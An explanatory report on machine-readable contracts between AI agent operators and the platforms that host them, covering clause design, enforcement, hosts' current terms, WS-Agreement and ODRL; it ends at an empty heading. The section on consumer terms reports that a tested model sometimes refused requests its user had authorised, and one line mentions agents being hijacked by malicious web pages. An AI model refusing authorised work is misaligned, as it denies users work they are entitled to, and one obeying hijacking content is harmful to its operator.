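# Machine-readable agreements between AI agents and the platforms that host them

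## The parties, the clauses and three questions to ask of each

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools to open files, call online services, send messages or pay invoices. Many agents depend on a platform that belongs to someone else. A firm may rent the machines its agent runs on, or the agent may log in to a shop or a bank and act there. The platform's owner wants limits on what the agent does, and the firm behind the agent wants the service to stay up and its records to stay private. A machine-readable agreement puts such terms into a fixed format that a program can parse, compare and, for some of the terms, check.

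### Two meanings of hosting

Cloud companies use "hosted agent" for an agent whose process they run. In Microsoft's product documentation, *What are hosted agents?*, the customer writes the agent and packs it into a container image (a bundle of the program and whatever it needs to run). Microsoft then starts and scales the agent, manages its conversation state and gives it an identity. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service in which Anthropic also supplies the model and the software around it, and stores the agent's conversation history, workspace state and outputs on its servers. Customers can move the workspace to their own machines, but the transcripts stay with Anthropic until the customer deletes them. An agent's process and its memory can therefore be in different places, so a term about "the agent's memory" has to specify which copies it covers.

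In the other meaning, the agent runs elsewhere and the platform only lets it in, as when an agent on a laptop logs in to an online shop. A website that admits a visiting agent sees its requests and can answer, slow down, charge for or refuse them. A company that runs the agent can also pause, copy, alter or delete it, and can usually look at everything it has stored. From here on, "hosted agent" means an AI agent that runs on, or acts inside, a platform controlled by someone other than its operator. An agent can be hosted in both senses at once, for example when it runs on a cloud company's servers while logged in to the firm's bank.

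### Who the parties are

The operator is the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts. The host controls the platform, which may be the machines the agent runs on or the service it visits. The model provider trains and serves the language model. The agent software turns a model into an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides this software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs the loop of planning, acting and observing the result, and the scaffold gives the model access to tools and services.

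One company can fill most of these roles. In its managed service, Anthropic is the host, the model provider and the supplier of the harness. The roles can also be split, and Microsoft (2026) advertised that customers of its updated platform can run models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Mistral under any agent framework. Each time an agent consults its model, it sends the model some of what it has stored, so a host's promise to leave the agent's records alone does not restrict a separate model provider that receives extracts from them. *HGC* (Majid, 2026), a proposed contract for organisations that switch between agent suppliers, treats sending a confidential document to a cloud model as a disclosure that needs its own authorisation, even if the agent never calls a conventional tool.

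*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI agents are not legal entities. The legal party to an agreement with the host is therefore normally the agent's operator.

### Machine-readable, bilateral, or both

A document can be machine-readable without being an agreement. The standard example is robots.txt, a convention that dates from 1994. A website's owner puts a short file at a fixed address, listing which parts of the site are open or closed to crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically. Any program can parse the file, but the owner writes it alone and no crawler replies. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, asks crawlers to honour the rules and adds that the rules are "not a form of access authorization".

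Compliance with robots.txt is uneven. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) served test pages from two of their own websites and logged every request from several AI search services. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's never requested the file, and the researchers could trace no such request to xAI's. OpenAI says the rules may not apply when a person started the fetch. According to *Anumati* (2026), a paper on consent between agents, the 2025 AI Agent Index surveyed 30 deployed agents and found that only 6 had an explicit statement that their crawlers respect robots.txt and 16 had no clear statement.

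The vocabulary is also limited. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that robots.txt cannot express identity, purpose, terms or price, and proposes a fuller file. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes another, agent-permissions.json, in which a website lists the interactions it allows. But the website alone writes each of these files, and when an agent's operator reads one, neither side has promised the other anything.

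Ordinary terms of service have the opposite defect. The customer does accept them, if only by ticking a box. *Anumati* comes from someone who once built a system that blocked every session until the user had accepted the current version, so that the company could later show who had agreed to which text and when. But the terms are written in prose, which two language models may read differently, and nothing settles which reading counts. A fixed format is meant to ensure that both sides' programs reach the same answer.

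A bilateral agreement has been accepted by both sides and places duties on both. The World Wide Web Consortium's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018), a standard for writing down rights of use, has separate document types for proposing terms and for agreeing to them. An Offer sets out one party's terms without granting anything yet, while an Agreement grants the rights and must name both the party giving them and the party receiving them.

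### What the parties write and how they seal it

W3C builds every policy from three kinds of rule. A permission lets a party do something, a prohibition forbids it, and an obligation (W3C calls it a duty) requires it. Any of them can carry a constraint, which compares two values, such as "the number of uses is smaller than 10". The kind of rule affects what counts as a breach. "The agent may spend up to 200 euros a day" and "the agent must not spend more than 200 euros a day" set the same ceiling, but a host that blocks a payment of 50 euros has arguably broken the permission and not the prohibition.

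A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a document's text. Changing a single digit produces a different hash, so if someone alters 200 euros to 2,000 after the two sides agree, the hashes no longer match. *Verifiable Data Access Contract (VDAC)* (Jovancevic, 2026), a draft protocol for agents that visit websites, uses the common SHA-256 formula and ties every later request to the contract's hash, which leaves little room to dispute which version applied.

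A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. In Jovancevic's design, the website and the agent both sign, and the two signatures show that both key-holders signed exactly this text. They don't show that either side kept to it, and on their own they don't identify a firm that a court could act against. To do that, someone has to authenticate the operator and link that identity to the agent, a step Chan and colleagues call identity binding.

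### The sample agreement

This section uses the example of a small firm whose agent keeps its books. The agent reads invoices, matches them against bank statements, pays small bills and stores what it has learned about each client. It runs on a hosting company's machines. The terms below are invented and short enough to test one by one.

```
agreement: bookkeeping agent
operator:  the firm
host:      the hosting company

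1. spending cap       prohibition, binds operator
   agent's payments > 200 EUR per calendar day

2. request limit      prohibition, binds operator
   agent's requests > 5,000 per calendar day

3. data use           permission, both sides
   use client data, only if purpose = bookkeeping

4. uptime             obligation, binds host
   service available >= 99.5% of each calendar month
   on failure: credit of 10% of that month's fee

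5. memory privacy     prohibition, binds host
   read the agent's memory

6. deletion           obligation, binds host
   delete the agent's memory 30 days after the end

7. exit               obligation, binds host
   before termination: 14 days' notice and an
   export of the agent's memory
```

A real contract would contain more than the sample does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists the minimum terms for a head agreement between two organisations whose agents deal with each other, including audit periods, dispute resolution, fallbacks for when an agent fails, and recourse through a guarantee, escrow or insurance. The sample has none of these, so each clause has to work without them.

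The clauses on memory depend on the host running the agent. If the firm ran the agent on its own computers and the agent only connected to the host's service, the request limit and the uptime promise would still apply almost unchanged, but the clauses on memory privacy and deletion would cover very little.

### Stating, enforcing, checking

Three questions apply to every clause. Can the parties state it precisely? Can anything make them keep it? If one side breaks it, can the other side or an outsider tell afterwards?

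Even a clause that is just a number takes more work to make precise than the block of text above suggests. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) works through a budget of 10,000 requests for an agent that looks for security holes in websites. Fetching one page involves a name lookup, a connection and an encryption handshake before the request proper, and an agent may batch several requests together. The paper counts only the web request itself, using the record of what actually happened, never the agent's own tally. The choice can matter a good deal, since xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests per user question in the measurements by Chen and colleagues. The uptime clause similarly depends on its measuring period. Over a 30-day month, 99.5% uptime allows 3 hours and 36 minutes of failure. Over a year it allows almost 44 hours, so a single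 40-hour outage would breach the monthly promise but not a yearly one.

A clause can be enforced by prevention, which makes a breach impossible, or by sanction, which answers a breach with a penalty, a loss of access or a legal claim. Writing the clause down does neither. As *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) observes of an agent's written instructions and agreements, "text alone cannot make it comply". The usual tool of prevention is a checkpoint, a separate program that the agent cannot alter and that allows or blocks each act before it takes effect. This works whatever the agent's reasons, even when a malicious web page has hijacked it. However, it works only for acts that go through the checkpoint, and Majid is explicit that a host cannot govern a private credential or a network route that bypasses it.

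A checkpoint also does little against a party who does nothing. It can enforce a prohibition by refusing an act, but refusing an act can't restore a failed server or delete a file on day 30. David and colleagues limit their guarantee to what computer scientists call safety properties, whose breach can be proved from a finite stretch of the record. They leave out liveness properties, which require that something eventually happen. A deadline helps with proof, because a missing deletion is a definite breach on day 31, but it gives the checkpoint nothing to block. The sample agreement therefore has to rely on sanctions for uptime, deletion and exit.

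Sanctions also have weaknesses. They cannot deter the agent, which has no money or job to lose, so they fall on the operator or the host. They also favour the host, which can cut off an agent in seconds, while a firm may need a lawyer to collect its uptime credit. Escrow, which Chan and colleagues list among devices that make commitments credible, narrows that gap by placing the money with a third party in advance. Sanctions also cannot undo some kinds of harm. Reid and colleagues note that once data has crossed to another organisation, the sender cannot take it back on its own.

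The last question, whether anyone can see the breach, is about auditing, which means checking afterwards, from records or by inspection, whether a party kept the clause. This depends on who holds the records. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents work across company lines, each organisation keeps its own logs, which stay separate unless somebody builds a way to combine them.

The spending cap does well on all three questions. Stating it takes one extra rule, for payments that may or may not have gone through. Suppose the agent sends 150 euros, the connection drops before confirmation arrives, and an hour later the agent tries to send 60 more. Majid insists that a missing reply doesn't prove that the payment failed. If the host ignores the first payment, the day's total may reach 210 euros, so a strict cap has to count that payment until someone has checked whether it went through.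 A host that handles the payments can then keep a running total and refuse any payment that would exceed the cap. This prevents a breach as long as the agent has no other way to pay, such as the firm's card number saved on a supplier's website. A breach would show up on the bank statement, which neither the host nor the agent writes.

The memory privacy clause is only four words long, but it does worse on all three questions. The host's machines have to read the memory to run the agent, and they probably copy it for backups. A usable version would therefore forbid access by the host's staff and by any program not needed to run the agent, and it would also have to cover the model provider. The parties can write this, but preventing a breach is much harder, because the checkpoint would have to stand between the host and its own disks, on machines the host controls. Processors that can attest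 remotely to what they are running are an attempt to provide such a checkpoint. A penalty clause is easy to add, but it depends on someone discovering the breach, and reading a file doesn't change it. The host keeps the access log, if there is one. The host's staff could therefore read the client ledger repeatedly without changing anything in the firm's own records.

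## What agent hosts' standard terms say today

A small firm that needs a host for its bookkeeping agent usually has to accept the host's standard terms rather than negotiate the seven clauses of the sample agreement. It often accepts them by clicking a button or starting to use the service. The terms of four hosts cover most of the ways an agent can depend on someone else's platform.

Cloudways, a hosting brand of the American company DigitalOcean, rents out machines with open-source agent software already installed, and customers bring their own account with a model provider. Its terms for this service, Managed AI Agents, date from 13 October 2026. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a platform for running agents built with any framework or model, according to its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025). Customers use it under the general AWS Customer Agreement of 1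 June 2026 and a long list of service terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic supplies both the model and the harness. The social network X is a host that agents visit by logging in to a person's account. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) summarises the changes in force since 9 October 2026.

### Who answers for the agent

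All four hosts hold the customer responsible for what happens on the customer's side. Cloudways' terms are the most thorough, making customers solely responsible for the agent's behaviour and outputs, and for any skills the agent has taught itself. Customers also pay any model provider charges the agent runs up if it gets stuck in a loop. AWS customers are responsible for all activity under their account, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS's breach caused it.

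X's new wording makes users responsible for their use of the service, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". An earlier version of the clause, which the tracking service ConductAtlas archived, covered prompts and outputs but did not mention autonomous actions. These features are part of X's service, so on a natural reading a user may be responsible for what an agent does even though X wrote and runs it.

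All four hosts forbid certain uses, such as mining cryptocurrency on AWS or training a competing model with Anthropic's services, but none lists what an agent may do. They leave the rest to the permissions the customer sets. Cloudways also offers ready-made instruction files for agents. Some include limits, but Cloudways warns that these limits are "guidance to the agent only" and that it does not enforce them. The agent's tools and passwords determine what it can do.

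Standard terms cover the sample's spending cap only a little better. AWS's AgentCore Payments feature passes messages between an agent, a wallet provider and a seller. Under the AWS Service Terms of 11 May 2026, the customer must put suitable safeguards in place and is solely responsible for the transactions. AWS may limit the amount, frequency or volume of payments at any time, but it does not commit to enforcing a limit the customer chose. The feature was then a preview. AWS had removed the preview label by 11 September, according to ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms*.

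### Reading, keeping and deleting the agent's memory

The sample forbids the host to read the agent's memory, and none of the hosts' terms covered here go that far. AWS comes closest, promising not to access or use customers' content except as necessary to provide the services or obey the law. Cloudways customers are also bound by DigitalOcean's *Terms of Service Agreement*, which lets DigitalOcean read and disclose any information when it reasonably believes that doing so is necessary on any of five grounds, including enforcing the terms, answering support requests and protecting the public.

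Anthropic treats customer content as confidential and promises not to train models on it. However, its *Service Specific Terms* allow it to retain and review inputs and outputs for safety when a customer uses "Covered Models", even if it had earlier promised to keep nothing. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists its strongest recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, as Covered Models and sets their retention period at 30 days.

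AWS and DigitalOcean both exclude access rules, usage policies and permissions from their definitions of customer content. If a firm attached its own machine-readable conditions to its agent's storage as a policy file, the privacy promise for customer content would therefore probably not cover the file.

The sample requires the host to delete the agent's memory 30 days after the agreement ends, whereas AWS promises not to delete a departing customer's content for at least 30 days. After the account closes, AWS deletes the content as described in its own technical documentation. Anthropic sets no deadline for deleting Managed Agents transcripts, though customers who host the service themselves store their own. If its automated safety systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. The Cloudways service terms include no retention period.

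Most of the available logs cover the agent, not the host. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now available in preview* (2025) describes dashboards that let an operator follow its agent's run in real time. These would help the firm find a duplicate payment, but they don't record which AWS employee opened a file. The firm would need a log of the host's own access for that. Anthropic offers such a log, along with encryption keys that the customer manages, to organisations it considers eligible. It also makes security audit reports available, including SOC 2 Type II reports, for which an outside auditor tests a company's controls over a period of months. Such a report covers the company's controls in general, so it doesn't show whether anyone read one firm's ledger in March.

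AWS customers must give AWS the information it reasonably requests to verify their compliance, and Anthropic's terms have a similar clause. Neither clause gives the customer a matching right to request information from the host.

### Suspension, exit and liability

A host can suspend a customer much faster than it can end the contract. AWS may suspend access immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use is a security risk, could harm other customers or could be fraudulent. Anthropic may suspend access before giving notice, and need only make reasonable efforts to give it in writing. It may also suspend a customer who has done nothing wrong, if legal obstacles or a material rise in cost affect the service or if one of its own vendors cuts it off. It accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension.

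For an ordinary termination, AWS and Anthropic both give 30 days' notice, which is better than the 14 days in the sample. AWS also lets customers who have paid their bills retrieve their content for 30 days afterwards. But this right doesn't apply when AWS terminates for cause, and "cause" includes the end of AWS's relationship with a company whose technology it uses. A customer that had done nothing wrong could therefore lose its right to retrieve the agent's memory. Anthropic's termination clause ends access and has no export period.

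Both companies cap their liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If the bookkeeping firm pays 50 euros a month and the host leaks the firm's entire client ledger, the firm can claim at most 600 euros. For beta services, Anthropic's cap is $1,000 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is lower. That may matter here because Managed Agents launched as a public beta (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Managed Agents in public beta*).

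The liability caps apply to both sides but protect them unequally. Under the AWS agreement, the cap doesn't apply to either side's promise to cover third-party claims. The customer's promise covers any third-party claim over its use of the service, while AWS's covers only intellectual property claims. So if a customer's agent pays the wrong supplier and the supplier sues AWS, the customer's liability to AWS is uncapped.

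Most of the table's details about X come from ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, a summary that a language model generated from the full text.

| | Cloudways | AWS | Anthropic | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 13 October 2026 | Agreement 1 June 2026; service terms 11 May 2026 | Current online terms | 9 October 2026 |
| Limits on the agent | Access the customer grants, within an acceptable use policy | Acceptable use policy; AWS may limit agent payments | Usage policy; no competing models | User answers for autonomous actions |
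| Host's use of data | DigitalOcean may read it on five grounds | To provide the service or obey the law | No training; safety review for Covered Models | Any purpose, including AI training |
| Retention | No period | No removal for 30 days after termination, with exceptions | Agent transcripts until the customer deletes them; flagged content up to 2 years | No period in X's summary |
| Logs and checks | Customer must review the agent's actions | Dashboards of the agent's run; customer helps AWS verify compliance | Access logs for eligible customers; customer answers compliance requests | None in X's summary |
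| Suspension | Immediate for active security risks; notice afterwards | Immediate, on notice | Reasonable efforts to give notice | Grounds include inactivity and legal risk |
| Ending the service | DigitalOcean may discontinue services, with notice where practicable | 30 days' notice; immediate for some causes | 30 days' notice; immediate if the law forbids the service | Grounds include lack of commercial viability |
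| Host's liability | None for the agent's skills, plugins or model charges | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees; at most $1,000 for beta services | $100 or the amount paid |
| Changes to terms | Under the DigitalOcean agreement | On posting | 30 days after posting; legal changes at once | Latest change posted 30 days ahead; continued use is consent |

### Who may rewrite the terms

In each case the host drafts the changes, and customers accept them by continuing to use the service. Anthropic gives 30 days' notice, except where a change in the law requires the update, and rules out retroactive changes. AWS's changes take effect when posted, and customers are responsible for checking the website. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a major function and 90 days' notice before it worsens a service level agreement, but the clause on amendments does not exempt these promises. As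 written, AWS could shorten the 12 months immediately by posting a new version, although a court might not allow it. AWS's *Customer Agreement What's Changed* (2026) lists two recent revisions, made within two weeks in May and June, on minor matters such as a postal address in Japan and the Amazon subsidiary that serves Mexico.

The customer has no equivalent power. AWS refuses to be bound by any term that a customer adds in an order, confirmation or other document. If the bookkeeping firm attached the sample agreement to its order, the agreement would have no effect under this clause, even if the firm had formatted and signed it correctly.

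Anthropic's terms also include a clause that treats neither party as the drafter. Courts often interpret an ambiguous term against whoever wrote it, and the clause is meant to keep customers from benefiting from that practice, even though Anthropic wrote the terms.

### Clauses a program could check

Many of these terms could be put into a structured format without loss, including the notice periods, the liability caps, the 30-day retention of Covered Model data and the choice of region in which AWS stores content. X's terms include an unusually simple example. According to ConductAtlas, a user who breaks the terms by accessing posts in bulk owes $15,000 for every million posts in a 24-hour period, or 1.5 cents a post. A program could calculate the amount from the number of posts, but it would still need a way to determine whether the access broke the terms.

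The same difficulty appears when the AWS retrieval promise is set out in the sample's format:

```
retrieval after exit     obligation, binds host
   keep content for 30 days after termination
   allow retrieval, only if amount owed = 0
   except if host terminated for cause
```

A program can check the first two lines from a calendar and a ledger. The last line depends on why AWS ended the contract. One permitted reason is a security risk that AWS "reasonably" determined to exist and that the customer could not remedy. The format can record that AWS gave this reason, but someone has to judge whether the reason was good.

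Many of the exact numbers have an exception of this kind. Customers can claim credits when an AWS service is down, but not for any period of suspension, and AWS decides when to suspend. The 12 months' notice does not apply in an emergency or where there is a "risk of harm". Anthropic's 30 days can become two years if a safety system flags the content. In each case the number is easy to encode, but the promise as a whole depends on somebody's judgement. Other clauses have no number, such as AWS's duty to take "reasonable and appropriate" security measures.

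Anthropic already automates part of one contract, the special agreement that American health organisations need with any supplier that handles patient records. A customer can download Anthropic's standard version and accept it online, and Anthropic ties the acceptance to the exact version downloaded. If the customer's software then requests a feature that the agreement does not cover, Anthropic's system generally rejects the request and lists the features that aren't covered. The system can check requests automatically because the parties have reduced what is covered to a list, though the signed text remains the authority. Managed Agents are not eligible for the arrangement, so a firm can't yet use it for a hosted agent.

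### Why hosts keep their discretion

Hosts have decent reasons for using vague terms. Many customers share the same infrastructure, and an agent that an attacker has taken over can harm people who never agreed to anything. Cloudways reserves the right to install a critical security patch without notice when delay would pose an imminent risk, for example because attackers are already exploiting the flaw. A fixed notice period would give those attackers more time to exploit it. Exact limits can also leave harmful behavior unrestricted, since an agent limited to 5,000 requests can still send 4,999 harmful ones. Hosts also can't promise to ignore court orders.

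Melcher, Culp and Harned write in *Building Responsible AI Agents* that platforms want the human users of visiting agents to be bound by their terms, but that it is uncertain whether an agent can bind anyone by clicking "accept". They suggest that developers have the agent pause and show the terms to its user or, at a minimum, log what it accepted and show the user afterwards. This would improve the evidence of consent, but the user could still only accept the terms or leave.

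Operators complain that they suffer the consequences of this discretion and get little explanation. The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately* cites a Tom's Hardware report about Belo, an Argentine startup that lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts after what it called a vague notice of a policy violation. One company's account can't establish whether the suspension was justified, but it does illustrate that a suspension may be hard to contest if the notice doesn't identify the act that caused it. A structured notice giving the clause, time and request concerned would help without limiting the host's power to suspend. Hosts may object that such detail would also help abusers avoid detection.

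Some hosts will negotiate their terms. DigitalOcean lets a separate written agreement override its standard terms. Anthropic accepts amendments that both sides sign, and its sales team handles custom versions of the health agreement. These routes presumably favour customers whose business is worth a lawyer's time. A firm paying 50 euros a month will get the standard text, subject to any limits set by statutes such as the EU Data Act.

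### Consumer terms and the duty of loyalty

Individuals who use an AI assistant have even less room to bargain. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a study for a Stanford research project on agents that serve their users, examined the April 2026 consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. It looked at whether any provider accepted the duties that the law places on a person who acts for someone else, such as loyalty and care. No provider accepted these duties or expressly refused them. The terms instead put the risk on the user through warnings that the output may be wrong, provision of the service "as is", clauses on the user's responsibility and low caps on liability. The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative lists Google's cap as the greater of $200 and 12 months' fees, and xAI's as the greater of $100 and the fees paid. Paying for a better tier made no material difference.

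Business terms can be more explicit. OpenAI's agreement for business customers states that neither party is the other's agent, and xAI's enterprise terms do the same. Greenwood regards this as standard risk management, not bad faith, but also as a choice, because software suppliers to American law firms commonly agree to act as the firms' confidential agents. Without that agreement, a client could lose legal protection for papers the firm shares with the supplier.

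Greenwood proposes that companies selling agents accept a few specific duties in a contract, accompanied by a file in which the user sets spending limits, approved sellers and exclusions. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, received these documents in 47 invented scenarios to test whether it would follow them. It offered the user a chance to confirm in all 47. A second model judged the results and passed 33 of the 40 consumer cases and all 7 business cases. In some of the failures, GPT-4o mini had refused requests that the user had authorised.

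The test concerns a model's answers, so it can't show whether a company would honour the contract when doing so became expensive. A supplier that built a bookkeeping agent on Claude could promise its customers loyalty even though Anthropic promises the supplier none. If a failure at Anthropic then caused the supplier to break that promise, the supplier might owe its customers far more than the year's fees it could recover from Anthropic.

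## WS-Agreement and the Dataspace Protocol: contract formats for services and data

Hosts still write their terms in prose, although a structured format for service contracts has existed for almost twenty years. In the early 2000s, research laboratories used grid computing to run large calculations on one another's computers, and they wanted programs to be able to book the machines. The Open Grid Forum, a standards group, published WS-Agreement for this purpose in May 2007. A later reissue corrected typing errors but did not change the binding part, according to StandICT.eu, a catalogue of technical standards.

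### Template, offer and agreement

Under the *Web Services Agreement Specification (WS-Agreement)* (Andrieux, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2011), the host may begin by publishing a template, which is a partly completed contract together with the values the host is generally willing to accept. The customer's program fills in the template and returns it as an offer, which the host's program accepts or rejects. Sending the offer commits the customer, so both sides are bound if the host accepts. The roles can also be reversed, with the host making the offer.

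In an example from the 2005 draft by Andrieux, Czajkowski and colleagues, a bank's template offers availability of 95%, 98%, 99% or 99.9% and an average response time of half a second, one second or two seconds. A customer asks for one-second responses at up to 1,000 requests a minute. The bank has capacity for only 500 and may reject the offer, even though it fits the template. The customer can try again with a lower number, but the bank can't propose 500 because the protocol has no message for counteroffers. The designers left negotiation out, and the Forum later proposed a separate extension for it.

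### What goes into the agreement

The agreement opens with its context, which names the parties and can set an expiry date. Service terms then describe what the customer gets. They can also define variables, such as the measured speed of a processor, for use elsewhere in the document.

Each guarantee term sets out a promise, the party that owes it, and the services it covers. The promise is expressed as a service level objective, a condition that has to be true, such as "uptime is at least 99.5%". A qualifying condition can restrict when the promise applies, and a list of "business values" can attach a penalty for missing the objective or a reward for meeting it. Either side can owe a promise. In the 2005 draft, for instance, a customer may have to deliver an input file on time so that the host can finish the job on time.

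WSAG4J is a Java software framework that implements the format. Its *Guarantee Evaluation Example* contains a complete guarantee term about processor speed, and the sample agreement's uptime clause can follow the same pattern. The version below assumes a monthly fee of 50 euros, so the 10% credit is 5 euros.

```
<wsag:GuaranteeTerm wsag:Name="UPTIME"
                    wsag:Obligated="ServiceProvider">
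  <wsag:ServiceScope wsag:ServiceName="AgentHosting"/>
  <wsag:QualifyingCondition>
    ACCOUNT_STATE eq 'Active'
  </wsag:QualifyingCondition>
  <wsag:ServiceLevelObjective>
    <wsag:KPITarget>
      <wsag:KPIName>UPTIME</wsag:KPIName>
      <wsag:CustomServiceLevel>
        UPTIME_PERCENT ge 99.5
      </wsag:CustomServiceLevel>
    </wsag:KPITarget>
  </wsag:ServiceLevelObjective>
  <wsag:BusinessValueList>
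    <wsag:Penalty>
      <!-- credit: 10% of the 50-euro fee -->
      <wsag:AssessmentInterval>
        <wsag:TimeInterval>P1M</wsag:TimeInterval>
      </wsag:AssessmentInterval>
      <wsag:ValueUnit>EUR</wsag:ValueUnit>
      <wsag:ValueExpression>5</wsag:ValueExpression>
    </wsag:Penalty>
  </wsag:BusinessValueList>
</wsag:GuaranteeTerm>
```

Suppose the service is down for five hours in April. April has 720 hours, so uptime is 715/720, or 99.31%. That is below 99.5%, so the host owes the firm 5 euros. It would owe the same amount if the service were down for the whole month. To make the credit grow with the downtime, the parties could add another guarantee term with a lower threshold, for example a further 20 euros if uptime falls below 95%.

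The qualifying condition above makes an exception only for suspended accounts, as AWS does. WSAG4J's example instead evaluates the guarantee only while the service is in the state "Ready". Copying that condition into an uptime clause could be a serious mistake, because if the monitoring software marks a crashed service as not ready, the guarantee switches off during the outage it is meant to cover.

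The interval P1M specifies a length of one month but not when it starts, so the parties also have to agree on a start date. If the months run from the 12th, outages of two and a half hours each on 10 April and 14 April fall into different months, and neither earns a credit. WSAG4J's example sets its interval to P5M, which means five months, though its writers may well have meant five minutes, which would be PT5M. A person reading the contract might question the value, but because the format is fixed, two programs would both read it as five months, which may not be what anybody intended.

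### Who measures the uptime

The 2005 WS-Agreement draft by Andrieux and colleagues explicitly leaves out how and where the values in a guarantee are measured. It also leaves out checking whether the parties are keeping the terms, on the grounds that this takes significant infrastructure and depends on the application. In WSAG4J, a monitoring system supplies the measured values, and the host would normally run that system because it runs the service.

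This gives the host a lot of influence over the result. If the host records the account as suspended for two of the five hours and those hours are excluded, uptime becomes 715/718, or 99.58%, and the firm gets nothing. The definition of uptime can also change the result. The bank in the 2005 draft defines availability as the probability of receiving a reply within 15 seconds, so it is measured in requests instead of hours. If the bookkeeping agent sends 90,000 requests in April and a five-hour outage at night loses 200 of them, availability is 99.78%. A shorter outage on the day a tax return is due might lose 900 requests and reduce availability to 99%.

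The firm could run its own test every minute, but a failed test may only mean that the firm's internet connection was down. Tests by a monitoring company that both sides name in the agreement would be more convincing. When WSAG4J finds a breach, it issues a penalty to an accounting component, which by default only writes a message to a log file. The host would have to connect that component to its billing system for the credit to be paid.

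Of the sample's other clauses, the request limit is easy to express, either as a promise by the firm or as a qualifying condition on the host's uptime promise. The memory privacy and deletion clauses fit the format less well. Privacy could become an objective such as `HOST_READS eq 0`, but only the host could supply the number. Deletion is difficult because the parties have no obligations under the agreement after it expires. If the agreement expired when hosting stopped, a duty to delete the memory 30 days later would lapse before it fell due. To avoid this, the parties would have to set the expiry date at least 30 days after hosting stops.

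### Why WS-Agreement stayed in research

A few software projects besides WSAG4J adopted the format. The service level agreement manager in FIWARE, an open-source platform, used WS-Agreement but supported only one-shot negotiation. Commercial hosts did not visibly adopt WS-Agreement.

*Modeling Service Level Agreements with Linked USDL* (2016) attributes the low take-up of service level agreement models to their design. The models usually covered only the technical side of a service, did not explicitly define their terms in a form that programs could use, and were hard to share on the web. The first two criticisms apply fairly well to WS-Agreement. Its designers wanted it to work for any service, so they left others to specify the language for conditions, the description of the service and the definition of each measurement. Two companies that supported WS-Agreement could therefore exchange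 a contract without either knowing what the other meant by "uptime".

The commercial reason is probably at least as important. Laboratories sharing computers had more incentive to cooperate than a host that can change its terms by posting a new page. Such a host gains little from a template that lets customers choose, or from a program that calculates what the host owes them.

### Negotiating over data

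The Dataspace Protocol is a more recent format, designed for companies that share data. It grew out of work by the International Data Spaces Association (IDSA). In a dataspace, each member keeps its data on its own systems and runs a connector, a program that lists what the member offers and negotiates with other members' connectors. The provider is the company that has the data, and the consumer is the company that wants it. A negotiation can pass through the following states.

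| State | Who acts | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| REQUESTED | Consumer | It has asked for a dataset, based on an offer |
| OFFERED | Provider | It has proposed terms |
| ACCEPTED | Consumer | It has accepted the latest offer |
| AGREED | Provider | It has sent the complete agreement |
| VERIFIED | Consumer | It has confirmed that agreement |
| FINALIZED | Provider | It has closed the negotiation, and the data can move |
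| TERMINATED | Either | One side has broken off |

Unlike WS-Agreement, the Dataspace Protocol lets the two connectors exchange counteroffers. A provider satisfied with the first request can go straight to the agreement. A connector moves to a new state only after the other side has acknowledged its message. If the two connectors still end up in different states, IDSA requires them to terminate the negotiation and start a new one. This prevents one company from believing it has a contract while the other thinks they are still negotiating.

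### A retention rule in ODRL

The terms themselves are in ODRL, the W3C language of permissions, prohibitions and duties. Suppose the firm shares the agent's memory with the host under a contract that ends on 30 June 2027. The sample's deletion clause then requires the host to delete the memory by 30 July. Without the header, the agreement could look like this:

```
{
  "@type": "Agreement",
  "uid": "urn:example:agreement-1",
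  "profile": "urn:example:hosting-terms",
  "assigner": "urn:example:firm",
  "assignee": "urn:example:host",
  "permission": [{
    "action": "use",
    "target": "urn:example:agent-memory",
    "constraint": [{
      "leftOperand": "dateTime",
      "operator": "lteq",
      "rightOperand": {"@value": "2027-06-30",
                       "@type": "xsd:date"}
    }]
  }],
  "obligation": [{
    "action": "delete",
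    "target": "urn:example:agent-memory",
    "constraint": [{
      "leftOperand": "dateTime",
      "operator": "lteq",
      "rightOperand": {"@value": "2027-07-30",
                       "@type": "xsd:date"}
    }]
  }]
}
```

The operator `lteq` means "less than or equal to", so the host may use the memory up to 30 June and has to delete it by 30 July. The two date constraints have the same form, but the first is meant to end a permission and the second to set a deadline for an obligation. W3C defines a constraint broadly enough to cover conditions on when a rule applies, so a careless program could conclude that the duty to delete also expires on 30 July, which would let the host keep everything by waiting until August.

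The parties can settle such questions in the line beginning "profile". A profile is an additional specification that adds terms to ODRL or defines them more closely. Contracts need one fairly often because ODRL's core defines only two actions, use and transfer. An open-ended contract would also need a term for "days since the contract ended", because the deletion date isn't known at signing. According to the W3C ODRL Community Group, a program that processes a policy with a profile must be able to interpret that profile. If the host's connector doesn't support the profile, it can still parse the file but can't determine what the host has promised.

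### What a connector can enforce

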